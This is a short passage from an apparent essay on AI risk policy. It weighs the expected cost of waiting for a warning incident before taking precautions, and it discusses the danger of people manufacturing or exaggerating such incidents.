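With invented values of p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, waiting has a lower expected cost only if the disaster would cost less than 19 times as much as the precautions. This calculation assumes that precautions work equally well before and after a warning, and it leaves out the harm to people hurt in the warning incident itself. Waiting can make sense for expensive precautions against a limited harm, but much less so for cheap ones such as keeping logs.

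Waiting for a warning may also tempt people to manufacture one. Someone who believes that only an accident can save the world has a reason to welcome one, or to present a contrived test as a near disaster. Those who want more work on preparing for warning shots mostly agree that this work should explicitly discourage anyone from manufacturing them. Exaggeration is a more ordinary danger, since officials will discount reports from campaigners who describe every case of chatbot rudeness as a near catastrophe.
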